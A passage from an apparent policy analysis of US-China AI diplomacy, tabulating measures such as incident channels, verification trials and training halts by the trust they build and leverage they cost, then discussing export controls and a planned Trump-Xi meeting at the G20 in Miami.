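| Incident channel | Each side learns whether the other's warnings are reliable | Almost none |
| Sharing safety research | Experts agree on tests and get used to disclosure | Little, if training methods stay private |
| Guidelines and verification trials | Inspectors have rules and equipment that both sides know | Little |
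| American rules first | Labs already have licences and reporting duties | Some, because the US can't sell a slowdown it has already adopted |
| Halt to large training runs | Both countries have counted their chips and admitted inspectors | A lot, because America's extra chips no longer speed up its research |
| Chip sales without AI conditions | Hardly at all | A lot, because China keeps the chips |
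| Publishing methods without conditions | Both sides learn more about who is ahead | A lot, and permanently |

Verification trials look like the best investment, because any serious exchange would need the equipment and the Plan A team thinks it will take one or two years to develop. The incident channel costs even less, but it will build trust only if officials use it to disclose minor embarrassing incidents before a major one occurs.

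Tighter export controls would add to American leverage, as IFP intends, but only until China's own chip industry catches up. Washington faces this deadline only if it means to trade some of the leverage for inspections, rather than just stay ahead. In that case, it should decide what it would accept while Beijing still wants the chips.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Without trading any chips or code, they could define what counts as an AI incident and put the promise about military decisions into one text that both governments publish.
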